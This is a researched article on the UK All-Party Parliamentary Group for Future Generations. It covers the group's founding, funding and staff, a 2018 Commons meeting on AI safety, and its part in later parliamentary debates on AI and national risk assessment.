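# The UK All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations and AI risk

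## What the group is, who runs it and who pays for it

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations is an informal group of UK MPs and members of the House of Lords from several parties. Its members want Parliament and government to give more weight to people not yet born. Students at the University of Cambridge set it up in October 2017 with help from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The students counted artificial intelligence (AI) among the possible causes of catastrophe, alongside pandemics and geo-engineering.

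The group dropped off Parliament's official list of all-party groups in March 2024 and returned to it in November 2025. In its busiest years, from 2019 to 2021, it had the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, and most of the claims about its influence come from those staff.

### What an all-party group is

All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) have no parliamentary powers, despite their name. They "are not official parliamentary bodies", according to *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, a report by the Commons Committee on Standards, which oversees the rules on them. Those rules go back to 1985. The version in force when the students founded the group was the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015). It required a group to be open to every MP and peer and to appear in the Register, the official list of all-party groups with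 their officers, outside staff and declared benefits. Unregistered groups could still meet, but they could not call themselves "All-Party" or "parliamentary", and they had lower priority for rooms.

Getting onto the Register was not hard. A new group elected its officers at an inaugural meeting and sent in its details within 28 days. It needed at least four officers, all MPs or peers, with at least one from the governing party and one from the main opposition. At least two officers, including the chair, had to be MPs, though a peer could be co-chair. After that the group had to meet twice a year. One meeting was normally an annual general meeting on the parliamentary estate, where members elected the officers again and five parliamentarians, including at least one MP, made a quorum.

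Parliament gives these groups no budget, so the active ones depend on outsiders. The secretariat, which organises events and handles research and paperwork, is usually a charity, a membership body or a consultancy, according to mySociety's *What happened to all the APPGs?* (2024). Under the 2015 rules, a group had to register any benefit worth more than £1,500 in a calendar year from a single outside source, and explain any outside funding for its secretariat. Once it received more than £12,500 in a year, in money or in kind, it also had to publish a statement of income and expenditure.

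People most easily confuse all-party groups with select committees, and the Commissioner's guide warned groups more than once against encouraging the mistake. A select committee is an official committee of one or both Houses. It has parliamentary clerks and can require witnesses and papers, and the government replies to its recommendations. An all-party group can invite a minister but cannot require one to attend, and any report it issues must state on the cover that neither House has approved it. The achievement that the Future Generations group's staff prized most in 2020 was persuading the Lords to set up an official committee on risk.

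### A student study and its first recommendation

The idea for the group came from a research project by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, members of the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, which CSER helped create in 2016. They compared how different political systems represent future generations. The group's *New Research* page lists their cases as Singapore, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland and Wales.

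Work of this kind had usually dealt with environmental and social problems. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) reported in *All parties for tomorrow* (2018) that Jones, O'Brien and Ryan's study added catastrophic and existential risks to the list and argued that rapid economic and technological growth makes a country more likely to notice an obstacle too late. FDSD was sympathetic to the study, as it had its own proposal for a Lords committee on future generations.

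The study ended with seven recommendations, the first of which was an all-party group. The others included an assessment of long-term risks for all legislation, an expert panel to advise policymakers, more public engagement, and a place for the rights of later generations in any new Bill of Rights. In the longer run, the three wanted a select committee of both Houses on future generations, comparable to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. An all-party group was by far the easiest of these to set up, since it needed only a handful of willing MPs and peers and no government decision. CSER said another reason for choosing it was that the group would have direct access to political decisions while remaining independent of ministers.

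CSER was also open about its own interest, writing that the new group would allow more productive discussion of future generations "and hence existential risk". The group's formal purpose was broader. FDSD's *New APPG for Cross-Party Dialogue on Future Generations* (2017) quotes it as being to "raise the profile of issues affecting future generations in Parliament" and to look for ways of representing them in institutions, with no mention of technology. Yet in a Huffington Post article that CSER excerpted, the students wrote that the group would focus on "extreme technological risks". MPs could therefore join out of concern for the climate or the care system while the people running the group cared most about extinction, and both would be acting within its stated purpose.

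CSER's accounts of who founded the group differ slightly. In its notice of the inaugural meeting, CSER suggested that the group was the first of its kind founded by parliamentarians rather than by governments or civil society. By the public launch in Parliament on 22 January 2018, CSER was crediting Cambridge students with creating it. The second account fits the facts better. Only MPs and peers could elect the officers, but the students did the research that led to the group and then ran its secretariat from CSER, with Jones and Tildy Stokes as coordinators.

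### Officers and members

The group started with four officers, the minimum. Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, was chair, and Bambos Charalambous, also Labour, was vice-chair. The other two were the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan and Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER. By March 2019 Charalambous had succeeded Zeichner and was co-chair with Lord Bird, founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*, who already had plans for a Future Generations Bill. Two years later the vice-chairs included Simon Fell, a Conservative, Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat, and Philippa Whitford of the Scottish National Party (SNP).

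Charalambous made the case for the group in *We must look to the long-term*, published by PoliticsHome. He argued that ministers have an incentive to make changes that people notice at once, because they have only a few years before the next election or reshuffle. He gave crime, poverty, social care and the risks of accelerating technology as examples of issues that suffer as a result.

The group had 18 MPs and peers as members at its launch and 23 in March 2019. Once the group had paid staff, its membership grew to 75 by April 2020 and 108 by June 2021. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) breaks the 108 down by party, but its party figures add up to 107.

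| Party or affiliation | Members, June 2021 |
|---|---|
| Labour | 38 |
| Conservative | 29 |
| Crossbench (peers who belong to no party) | 19 |
| Scottish National Party | 6 |
| Liberal Democrat | 6 |
| Green | 3 |
| Democratic Unionist Party | 2 |
| Non-affiliated | 2 |
| Plaid Cymru | 1 |
| Bishop | 1 |

Brian and Hilton called this "fairly balanced". The list was cross-party, but Conservatives made up little more than a quarter of it at a time when they had a large majority in the Commons, and any change in policy had to go through a Conservative government. The membership total also somewhat overstates the group's strength in Parliament, because a member is just a parliamentarian who has agreed to be on a list. The median event drew 13 of them. A better measure is the number who staff thought would actively champion the subject, which was seven MPs and at least four peers.

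### The secretariat and its money

Students and volunteers ran the group for its first year and a half. They held events about every three months, which drew outside guests but few parliamentarians. In late 2018 the students chose two successors, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who took over in March 2019. According to the group's *About the Secretariat* page, Hilton had spent five years as a civil servant, including work on civil nuclear safety and on financial stability at the Treasury. He had also founded Effective Altruism London, a branch of the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Baylon had worked in cybersecurity and defence research, including at the think tank Chatham House. Both were research affiliates of CSER, and they provided the secretariat through their own think tank, the Centre for Policy Foresight. Natasha Brian joined them in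 the spring of 2020.

Hilton reviewed the project in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (December 2025). The table follows his account of who worked when and adds the student period.

| Period | Secretariat | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 to March 2019 | Students and volunteers | Launch and first events |
| March 2019 to January 2021 | Hilton (80% of full time), Baylon (20%), Brian (full time from spring 2020) | Report on risk management, inquiry into long-term policy-making, Future Generations Bill |
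| February 2021 to March 2022 | Brian (full time), Hilton (20%), Baylon (20%) | Campaign for the bill, scheme to check new bills for long-term effects |
| April to October 2022 | Baylon (20%), Hilton (10%) | Foresight paper for the UN Development Programme |
| About November 2022 to January 2024 | Baylon (full time) | Scenarios for Ukraine |
| January 2024 to October 2025 | Nobody | None |

Hilton, replying to a reader's question, compared the job to being a personal assistant who also sets the direction. Most of the work was emailing to invite speakers, book rooms, find out what an MP cared about and give that MP something useful to do.

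The group was cheap to run. Hilton recalls a budget of about £30,000 at the start. The APPG for Future Generations put its costs for the 15 months to May 2020 at £38,000 in its first impact report. Of this, £29,250 paid for Hilton's four days a week and £7,300 for Baylon's one day a week. Lord Rees and CSER staff helped for free. Hilton reckoned the cost would have been nearer £80,000 if he and Baylon had charged what they could earn elsewhere. Brian and Hilton give a total of £63,500 for the 13 months to June 2021, which paid for about 1.7 full-time posts.

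The money came almost entirely from the effective altruism movement and funders close to it. The first impact report lists the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders. The second lists only the last two. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $250,000 and Effective Altruism Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund, over $60,000, according to *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. That is more than double the spending in the two impact reports, which stop a year earlier. Some of the difference probably paid for later work, and some for research that the staff did outside the group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave extra money for the report on risk management, which Hilton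 and Baylon wrote as CSER affiliates. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also lists the group, so entrepreneurs who give through that charity contributed too.

Even so, the secretariat was short of money for much of this time. Hilton tried and failed to raise enough to expand its policy research. At the start of 2021 he took another job and cut his hours to about one day a week.

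### Whose agenda?

Critics of all-party groups have long argued that outside funders can use them to buy access to Parliament while appearing respectable. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation quoted by mySociety, accepts that the groups can inform debate but objects to MPs and peers taking "all-expenses-paid trips" from regimes with poor records on corruption and human rights. In a July 2023 Commons debate on tighter rules, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), one MP spoke of "clamping down on the risk of improper lobbying" but added that they knew of no particular case. King's College London's guide for academics, *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, treats outside funding as an opportunity because it pays for research and events that the groups could not otherwise afford.

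The Future Generations group's funders were charitable and it named them, and nothing known about it resembles the paid trips. A sceptic might worry about how narrow its support was. Funds close to a single movement paid for nearly everything, and the person who did most of the work up to 2021 came from that movement.

The group says in both impact reports that it "is not a lobby group". It says that it offers non-partisan support to any parliamentarian who cares about the future, and that any effect it has comes through those parliamentarians. The secretariat says on its website that it keeps its organisation separate from its funders, and that members and staff set the agenda before staff look for people willing to fund it.

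The first part of that answer is weak. Brian and Hilton estimated that campaigns took up 35% of staff time in 2020–21, compared with 20% for running events and recruiting members. The staff drafted speaking notes for Hobhouse and newspaper articles for Fell and Lord Bird, and their targets for the year included at least one policy change that they could trace to their own work. All of this resembles lobbying, and lobbyists also work through parliamentarians and across parties. The claim to independence from funders is better supported by what happened when the staff changed.

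Brian resigned in March 2022. Baylon took over most of the work, and late that year she left her other job to run the secretariat full time. Under Hilton, the group's programme had followed members' interests but also, he admits, his own, which were long-term decision-making, national risk management and pandemic preparedness. Under Baylon, it moved to defence, scenario planning and Ukraine. The group worked with a cross-party body in the Ukrainian parliament, the Inter-factional Union "Strategic Foresight for Ukraine", formed in May 2022. With support from the UN Development Programme, the two groups held workshops with dozens of experts over six months, then published scenarios for Ukraine's reconstruction. The report came out in March 2023 according to the group's website, or in June according to Hilton, who gives its title as *Ukraine 2040 Scenarios*. Baylon wrote it with Ievgen Kylymnyk,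 formerly of the UN agency's office in Ukraine, and Charalambous was one of its three parliamentary patrons.

The Ukrainian parliament was to use the scenarios to stress-test policies it was considering, and the scenarios were also to inform the work of Ukraine's national recovery council. It is hard to establish whether either happened. Hilton lists the creation of the Ukrainian union among the group's key impacts, but he did not work on it and says he has not examined it in much depth. He reports that the union was still active in late 2025.

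Reconstruction planning in wartime calls for long-term thinking, but it is not the kind of work that a fund for reducing existential risk normally pays for. Hilton concedes that for a time funders aligned with effective altruism may have been "funding work that did not closely match their interests", and that he could have warned them more clearly. This counts against the idea that the funders were steering the group, and the evidence suggests that the staff set its direction. One or two people did nearly all the work, so a change of staff was enough to change the subject, and AI risk stayed on the programme only while someone in the secretariat chose to include it.

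### The lapse of 2024 and the return

Dependence on one person also ended the group's first period of operation. Early in 2024 Baylon had a family emergency and went to the United States. The group had no steady funding to hire a replacement, and in March it came off the Register.

New rules for all-party groups took effect on 31 March 2024 and may have played a part in this. PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes* (2024) summarises them. A group must now have exactly four officers, two of them from the Commons, and at least 20 members. No MP may be an officer of more than six groups, and no foreign government may provide or fund a secretariat. Groups must also report more about their finances and about the help they receive. mySociety links these rules to the disappearance of many groups from the Register that spring.

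Hilton attributes the lapse to the loss of the secretariat, which is enough to explain it, and does not mention the new rules. On its 2021 figures, the group would have had five times as many members as the rules required. It would have had to reduce its number of officers, since it then had a chair, a co-chair and at least three vice-chairs, and do more reporting. A group with staff could easily have done both. The rules can only have made survival less likely for a group with nobody to call the meeting or fill in the forms, but there is no sign that they caused the lapse.

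The general election of July 2024 would have forced the group to start again anyway. Every group in the new Parliament must hold an inaugural meeting, elect officers and apply within 28 days, even if it existed before, according to the registration form that the All-Party Parliamentary Health Group (2024) completed that autumn. Charities told PoliticsHome that they were finding the process "very difficult".

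Baylon began to revive the group in mid-2025. It registered again and resumed its events that November, and in December it held a joint event with the Ukrainian union. Hilton, who has now left the project, wrote in December that the group had new officers but did not name them. The last known officers are Charalambous, chair in March 2023, and Lord Bird, co-chair in October 2021. The inquiry into long-term policy-making that the secretariat began in 2019 was still unpublished, and Baylon planned to rewrite it. Baylon is looking for funders.

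## The 2018 meeting on AI safety and the group's part in later AI debates

The group held its only known meeting on AI safety in its first year, when students still ran it. On the evening of 19 July 2018, four researchers spoke in the House of Commons under the title "How do We Make AI Safe for Humans?" The group's later work on AI was limited to an event on drones, research plans that were never fulfilled, and a few lines in speeches about other subjects. By the end of 2025 it had published no report on AI safety.

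### A series on technological risk

AI came up at the group's launch in January 2018. Angus Hanton, who attended for the Intergenerational Foundation, reports that Lord Rees named biology, cyber and AI as the technological risks that worried him. That summer the students began a series of meetings called "Managing Technological Risk". The first, on 5 June, was about "Black Sky" hazards, which are events that could cut off electricity across a large area. According to CSER, Lord Harris argued there that the drive to make infrastructure cheaper and more efficient had left it with too little spare capacity to cope.

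The AI meeting was the second event of the APPG for Future Generations, which lists it on its website as "Long-Term AI Risks". The list of events ends in September 2019.

| Date | Subject |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Infrastructure resilience and Black Sky hazards |
| July 2018 | Long-term AI risks |
| September 2018 | Biotechnologies and pandemics |
| November 2018 | Environmental resource management |
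| December 2018 | Nuclear risks and global governance |
| May 2019 | Technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air |
| June 2019 | Drones, swarming and the future of warfare |
| September 2019 | Round table on the inquiry into long-term policy-making |

### Felten and Bostrom on where AI was heading

Lord Rees chaired the July meeting and asked the audience to think about how AI would look from the 22nd century, which some of them might live to see. CSER published a full account of what the speakers said.

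Edward Felten had been a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House and directed a technology policy centre at Princeton. He expected AI to remain narrow, with each system limited to one well-defined domain, such as driving or chess. Progress would then be roughly linear, without the runaway improvement, or "intelligence explosion", that some researchers fear. Society would face a series of small shocks as machines took over one kind of task after another, while people continued to coordinate and develop the technology.

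Felten therefore told policymakers to worry about people more than machines. People could lose control by building systems so complex and interconnected that nobody could understand or secure them. They could attack one another with autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare, or build machines for surveillance and social control. He saw little evidence that AI would leave humans with nothing to do, but he expected it to demand more flexibility than many workers could manage. He advised experimenting while these problems were still growing slowly, because governments would need the experience later.

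Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, disagreed with the forecast. He thought there was a real chance that a general AI superior to humans would emerge within a few decades. He pointed out that the recent excitement over AI was about systems becoming less narrow. Deep learning allowed an algorithm to learn from raw data, whereas earlier methods needed a person to break each problem into parts and write rules for them.

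Bostrom set policymakers three challenges. The first was control, or how to be sure that AI systems keep doing what people intend as they become more powerful. He considered it virtually certain that such systems would eventually harm humanity if nobody solved this problem, and he thought the field had far too few resources. The second was international coordination. Countries have a long record of turning new technologies into weapons and tools of oppression, and a race for AI between nuclear-armed states alarmed him. The third was the harm that humans might do to AI. Most people accept that a laboratory mouse can suffer, but there were no criteria for deciding when a digital mind might deserve similar concern. He warned that without such criteria, people could commit moral atrocities unknowingly.

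Both men feared a loss of control. Felten worried that people would build a tangle of systems and then fail to understand them, while Bostrom worried that a capable system would stop doing what its makers want. This difference affects how much time governments have. Felten's plan to learn by experiment works if the early failures are small, but on Bostrom's view the failure that matters most could be too large to learn from.

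Felten's forecast of narrow systems has turned out wrong. A single large language model can now write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about medicine. In January 2026, APPG AI, a separate all-party group on AI, held a session in the Lords on the shift these models have driven, recorded in its *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026). The programme included "agentic" systems, which take actions as well as producing text, and the governance of increasingly general AI. Slow growth is also hard to defend as a description of the past few years. Felten's warnings about misuse have held up much better. APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026) treats AI-enabled weapons as a current question for UK defence and draws on evidence from a serving Royal Air Force officer.

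### Bryson and Avin on what governments could do

Joanna Bryson, then a Reader in AI at the University of Bath, doubted that there was any mysterious general intelligence to be discovered. She suggested that nothing was more general than applying Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief given new evidence, which AI systems could already do. In her account, intelligence is computation, a physical process that turns perception into action and uses resources. Forgetting this leads people to credit AI with powers that no real machine could have. Her account also explains why progress in AI had depended on computing power at least as much as on new theory.

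Bryson's policy questions were about how many resources to create and how to divide them. She argued that AI would make individual people more "exchangeable" by reducing the value of skills they had spent years acquiring, and so would probably increase inequality. The number of jobs might not fall, because employers may hire more workers when each one is more productive, but the new jobs would tend to need technical skills that not everyone could gain. Bryson also expected the differences between communities to matter less to the global economy, which would push local concerns down the political agenda. She thought a universal basic income would make that worse. This was her most debatable claim, since a guaranteed income could also help people stay in places where work had become scarce.

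Bryson and Felten largely agreed about work. Bryson concluded that policy should focus on people and not just on technology, which is in some tension with Bostrom's third challenge, that governments should also consider the interests of machines.

Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher and former software engineer, did not think that policymakers had to choose one kind of risk. Some risks were near and others distant. Some came from the technology itself, others from malicious users, and others again from complex global systems in which no single person or machine was to blame. He then considered four levels at which a government might act:

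- **Algorithms.** Regulation was very unlikely to work here, because ideas spread.
- **Hardware.** This was far easier to regulate, since computing power is unevenly distributed and countries with more of it have more control. But governments knew very little about what people were using it for.
- **Data.** Regulation was already a subject of lively debate, and most people thought governments could do better.
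- **Talent.** Educating, employing and monitoring AI specialists looked most like the ordinary business of government.

Bryson's point about computing power supports Avin's view of hardware, because if progress depends on machines as much as on ideas, control over the machines matters. Avin thought the UK well placed to help shape international norms and train engineers, but he warned that its specialists could easily leave.

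Avin was right that computing power is concentrated, though this has not given the UK much control. APPG AI's 2026 programme includes a session on how American control of computing power, cloud platforms and large models affects British autonomy. Another is on how the UK can attract and keep AI talent, which was Avin's worry in 2018. The government's approach is to regulate what people do with AI more than what goes into it, and use was not one of Avin's four levels. In May 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the government was building up the AI Security Institute and a wider industry for testing AI, and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*.

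### Drones and swarms

The group's next event with substantial AI content was on 11 June 2019, three months after Hilton and Baylon took over from the students. It was a joint meeting with the all-party groups on drones and on international security, and it related to Felten's concern about people using machines to attack one another.

David Hambling, a journalist who had written a book on small drones, described how quickly the weapons were getting cheaper. CSER's *APPG for Future Generations* (2019) gives his figures. A Reaper, a large surveillance drone, cost about $17 million. A Switchblade, which fits in a backpack and carries a small warhead, cost about $70,000, and the research organisation MITRE had built something comparable for $2,000. ISIS and Houthi forces were already arming consumer drones.

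AI was making these weapons more capable as well as cheaper. Hambling said that prototype drones using deep learning could tell swimmers from sharks with 90% reliability, compared with 20% for a human operator. In a true swarm the drones coordinate with one another, so one person could in principle direct thousands. The largest military swarm anyone had displayed was a Chinese one of 200 drones. Hambling said the technology already existed for the attacks in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign film in which small drones use facial recognition to hunt down and kill individuals. He also returned to the subject of the group's first technology meeting, warning that coordinated strikes on electricity substations could cause a long blackout.

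Sebastian Brixey-Williams of the British American Security Information Council spoke about drones at sea. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack because an enemy cannot find them and so cannot stop them from retaliating. In *Drones, Swarming and the Future of Warfare*, Baylon, Hilton and Gupta report the concern that underwater drones could change this and make the UK's planned Dreadnought submarines vulnerable long before the end of their working lives. Brixey-Williams wanted the states with the most advanced technology to discuss, among other things, whether states could agree not to use drones to trail nuclear submarines autonomously. This proposal was narrower and more practical than anything the 2018 panel had offered.

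### Plans for AI research

The group did intend to return to AI. Founders Pledge described these plans in an undated profile, written after work on the Ukraine scenarios had begun but before the 2024 election. With more money, the group hoped to do research and run events on large language models, the cybersecurity of AI systems and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

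None of this research had appeared by the end of 2025. On its website, the APPG for Future Generations lists publications on representing future generations, risk management and the reconstruction of Ukraine, as well as a paper that Hilton wrote with a food security specialist. Hilton names no publication on AI either, and the only event he mentions since the group's return is the one with its Ukrainian partners.

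Lack of money is a reasonable excuse for part of this, since the plans depended on new funds and the group soon lost its only member of staff. Meanwhile, other bodies took up the same subjects. A Lords committee published a report on AI in weapon systems on 1 December 2023. UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* lists a possible binding treaty among the outcomes considered. Another Lords committee reported on large language models. In 2025, UNA-UK reports, the all-party group on human rights co-hosted a Westminster round table on autonomous weapons with the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

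### The separate all-party group on AI

In AI policy, people most easily confuse the Future Generations group with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI). The APPG AI is older, having started in January 2017, and has its own secretariat, the Big Innovation Centre. Its co-chairs in 2026 are the Labour MP Allison Gardner and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones.

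The two groups also have different aims. APPG AI wants "to unleash the full potential of AI in all sectors" while ensuring responsible use. Its advisory board includes people from Meta, BT, Deloitte and Santander, alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which work on the risks of advanced AI. It plans at least six evidence sessions a year, on subjects from welfare and autonomous vehicles to fusion energy, and publishes reports and transcripts. Safety is one of many themes in its work. APPG AI calls itself Parliament's "only permanent, authoritative voice" on AI, which is a strong claim for any all-party group. Still, an all-party report on AI is far more likely to have come from APPG AI than from the Future Generations group.

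### The debate on global human security

The Future Generations group's best-documented attempt to bring its ideas into a parliamentary debate concerned security. According to the group's first impact report, the secretariat had started working with Wera Hobhouse by May 2020 to broaden the idea of national security to include global and future threats. In January 2021 Hobhouse tabled an early day motion on this theme. Such motions let MPs register support for a cause but rarely lead to a debate. Hobhouse's motion received 17 signatures (UK Parliament, 2021).

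She did better with the Backbench Business Committee, which gave her a debate on 13 April 2021 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Brian and Hilton report that the secretariat helped her apply, drafted her speaking notes and an article, briefed other members and contacted the minister's office. This makes the group's part in getting the debate clear by the standards of this kind of work.

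AI had a very small part in the debate. The Hansard text in Street Guide's *Global Human Security* (2021) shows that Hobhouse, who introduced herself as the group's vice-chair, named AI twice. It came first in a list of threats that also included cyberwar, organised crime, pandemics and the climate. She later named AI and synthetic biology as future technologies whose risks a Future Generations Bill would make governments plan for, but she did not say what those risks were.

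Other MPs talked mostly about aid cuts, climate change, conflict and nuclear weapons. Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist Party came closest to the group's interest in extinction. He said technological progress had put "humanity's future at stake" and called for an international treaty on such risks, an idea he credited to the law professor Guglielmo Verdirame. Shannon's examples were nuclear war, climate breakdown and pandemics.

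James Cleverly, replying as a Foreign Office minister, discussed AI in answer to a question about cyber-attacks. He warned that facial recognition must not become "a tool of repression" and said that a national AI strategy was coming soon. Earlier he had divided the country's challenges into hostile regimes, new technologies that states, terrorists or criminals might abuse, and existential threats. His examples of existential threats were pandemics and climate change. The government therefore saw AI as a danger because of who might use it, which was Felten's position in 2018, not Bostrom's.

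The following month the secretariat drafted some words for Hobhouse to use in the Queen's Speech debate. That time she spoke only of "risks from future technologies", without naming AI.

### The AI debates of 2023 to 2026

Matt Warman, a Conservative, opened a Commons debate on AI on 29 June 2023 and called it extraordinary that there had been no general debate on the subject before (Street Guide). A month later, Lord Ravensdale opened a Lords debate on advanced AI and its risks, and said that several crossbench peers had proposed the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

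Several speakers in these and later debates credited sources other than the group for their information. In July 2023 Lord Fairfax thanked an AI researcher at Cambridge, whom Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) does not name. The researcher may have worked at CSER, but Cambridge has other centres that study AI. Westminster Brief's *AI safety* reports that Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP and a member of APPG AI, opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 by thanking a colleague and the writer of a book on AI and extinction. In June 2026 Lord McNally credited the hearings of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

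Bostrom had raised the fear of extinction in the Commons in 2018, and peers later raised it much more bluntly in the Lords. Opening a debate in January 2026, Lord Fairfax urged ministers to protect humanity from superintelligence and feared that they might have only five years to do so (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Goldsmith supported the warning with a statement that hundreds of AI experts had signed, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that a peer also credits in City AM's *Parliament debates the pressing case for AI regulation*. Ministers tend to cite official bodies. For example, a minister in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the international AI summits, the G7, the United Nations and the national AI security institutes.

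Lord Rees's ideas did reach one of these debates. In November 2024, when peers discussed the committee report on large language models, Lord Strasburger quoted a talk in which Rees compared precautions against catastrophe to fire insurance, but Rees had given that talk about ten years earlier, before the group existed. According to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, Strasburger also complained that the report gave existential risk only seven of its 259 paragraphs.

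Official committees also questioned the group's experts in a more formal setting. Rees was on the Lords committee on risk when it questioned Simon Beard of CSER and Stephen Cave of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in January 2021 (Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, 2021). Lord Clement-Jones of APPG AI was on the same committee. Bostrom returned to Parliament in October 2023 to give evidence for the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and diplomacy* (2023).

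MPs and peers often use a briefing without saying who wrote it, so the group could have helped some of these speakers. The Institute for the Future of Work, the secretariat of a different all-party group, on the future of work, says it briefed Lord Hannett for a Lords debate on AI regulation and quotes the question he asked. The Future Generations group is unlikely to have had much hidden influence, because its only full-time worker was busy with Ukraine in the summer of 2023, and when the Lords debated language models in November 2024 the group had no staff and was not on the Register.

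## The Lords committee on risk and the review of national risk assessment

The group can point to more results from its work on risk in general than from its work on AI. In 2020 its staff began working on how the government prepares for disasters of all kinds, with AI as one possible disaster among many. They claim credit for a House of Lords committee on risk and a government promise to review how it assesses national risks. The committee sat and the government made the promise, but it is harder to say how much the group contributed to either.

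### Lord Rees's proposal

Each year the Lords sets up a few special inquiry committees, which study one subject for about a year, report and disband. Peers send in proposals, and the Liaison Committee, which shares out committee resources, chooses among them. In spring 2020 it had 24 proposals, including one from Lord Rees on risk assessment and risk planning. The group's first impact report describes this proposal as a joint effort by the secretariat and Rees, supported by 16 other members.

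Hilton's later review dates the committee's confirmation to April 2020, which is too early. At the end of that month the Liaison Committee paused the whole process because of the pandemic, as it explained in *A Covid-19 Committee* (2020). It shortlisted Rees's idea on 17 June, according to its *Decisions Document* (2020), and recommended it to the House of Lords on 29 July. The House appointed the committee on 15 October.

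Rees made his case on 13 July, in a hearing that the Liaison Committee published as *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020). The national risk register had said that a new virus might kill up to 100 people in the UK. He argued that the country was just as complacent about other rare catastrophes, such as a collapse of the electricity grid or an engineered disease. He said that if the government multiplied the likelihood of such events by their cost, as an insurer would, it would be spending billions of pounds or more on preventing and coping with them, and that actual spending was "peanuts in comparison".

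He told the hearing that 21 peers had expressed interest, but he did not mention the group. Lord Arbuthnot, the Conservative peer who chaired the new committee, also credited Rees when the House of Lords debated its report in January 2023. The group may still have helped, since staff who help a peer with a proposal are rarely mentioned in public, and Rees had been one of its first officers. But Rees was also the Astronomer Royal and a member of the Lords, and he could cite the pandemic in support of his proposal, so he could probably have secured the committee without the group's help.

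### What the committee found

The committee had 12 members. It heard 85 witnesses, received 99 written submissions and read the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which departments use to plan for emergencies. It published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021.

The committee concluded that the government's system was too secretive and too centralised, and had left the UK vulnerable. The risk assessment gave too little weight to unlikely events with very large effects. It also dealt poorly with slow-moving risks and with failures that spread between systems. Local emergency planners and businesses could not get the information they needed, and the Treasury's rules discouraged spending on prevention.

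The committee also found that officials had ignored good advice. Exercise Cygnus in 2016 had shown that the UK could not cope with a severe pandemic, but the government never properly acted on its main lessons. The 2018 Biological Security Strategy devoted one of its 48 pages to implementation.

The committee mainly recommended an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a Government Chief Risk Officer, to audit the country's readiness. It also wanted a spending target for resilience and a revived ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards. Since nobody can predict every disaster, it thought the government should build a general ability to recover and rely less on plans for individual risks.

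AI was one of the committee's early case studies, along with biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries, but it was less prominent in the report. The report's 11 boxes include ones on climate change, space weather, biological threats, Covid-19 and a damaged reservoir in Derbyshire, but none on AI. In its summary, the committee warns about malicious use of technologies that can do good or harm, without naming AI. In the January 2023 debate, one committee member named artificial general intelligence, alongside climate change, as a long-term risk for which assessment and planning were inadequate.

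The government accepted all but two of the recommendations, at least in principle, and Arbuthnot said the two it rejected were not central. In December 2022 it published a Resilience Framework. Oliver Dowden, a minister, acknowledged in a letter to peers that the framework built on the committee's work, though officials had been developing it while the committee sat. The government also appointed a head of resilience and brought back the ministerial subcommittee. It did not create a Chief Risk Officer, and Arbuthnot complained that the framework was "shy" about independent challenge.

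### The group's paper on risk management

Hilton and Baylon had already reached several of the same conclusions in *Risk management in the UK*, which CSER published in November 2020. They interviewed twelve current and former civil servants from departments including the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence. According to the APPG for Future Generations, most of these interviews took place in 2019, so the research began before Covid-19 exposed the system's faults.

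They thought the UK's system was good by international standards but had serious gaps. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, sent to the Lords committee in February 2021, explains the reasoning in detail. The assessment left out any scenario less likely than one in 100,000 years, although such estimates are little more than guesses for unfamiliar risks. It also covered only the next two years, whereas until 2019 it had covered five. This excluded dangers that were unlikely to arrive soon but could grow. Hilton's first example was new technologies, which would include AI.

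A second problem was the assessment's impact scale, which ran from one to five and gave a five to any event with more than 1,000 deaths. The lower bands ended at 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths, rising fivefold each time. Had the scale continued, level seven would have ended at 125,000 deaths and level eight at 625,000. Hilton put Covid-19 at seven or eight, but on the official scale it scored the same as a disaster that killed 1,001 people.

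The assessment also described each danger through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and Hilton found that officials chose these scenarios partly because they were reasonable to prepare for. For influenza, they used the 1918 pandemic and set aside a form of bird flu that might kill 60% of those infected, because the health service could hardly prepare for it. A minister comparing two scenarios might not realise that they partly reflected judgements about what the government could manage.

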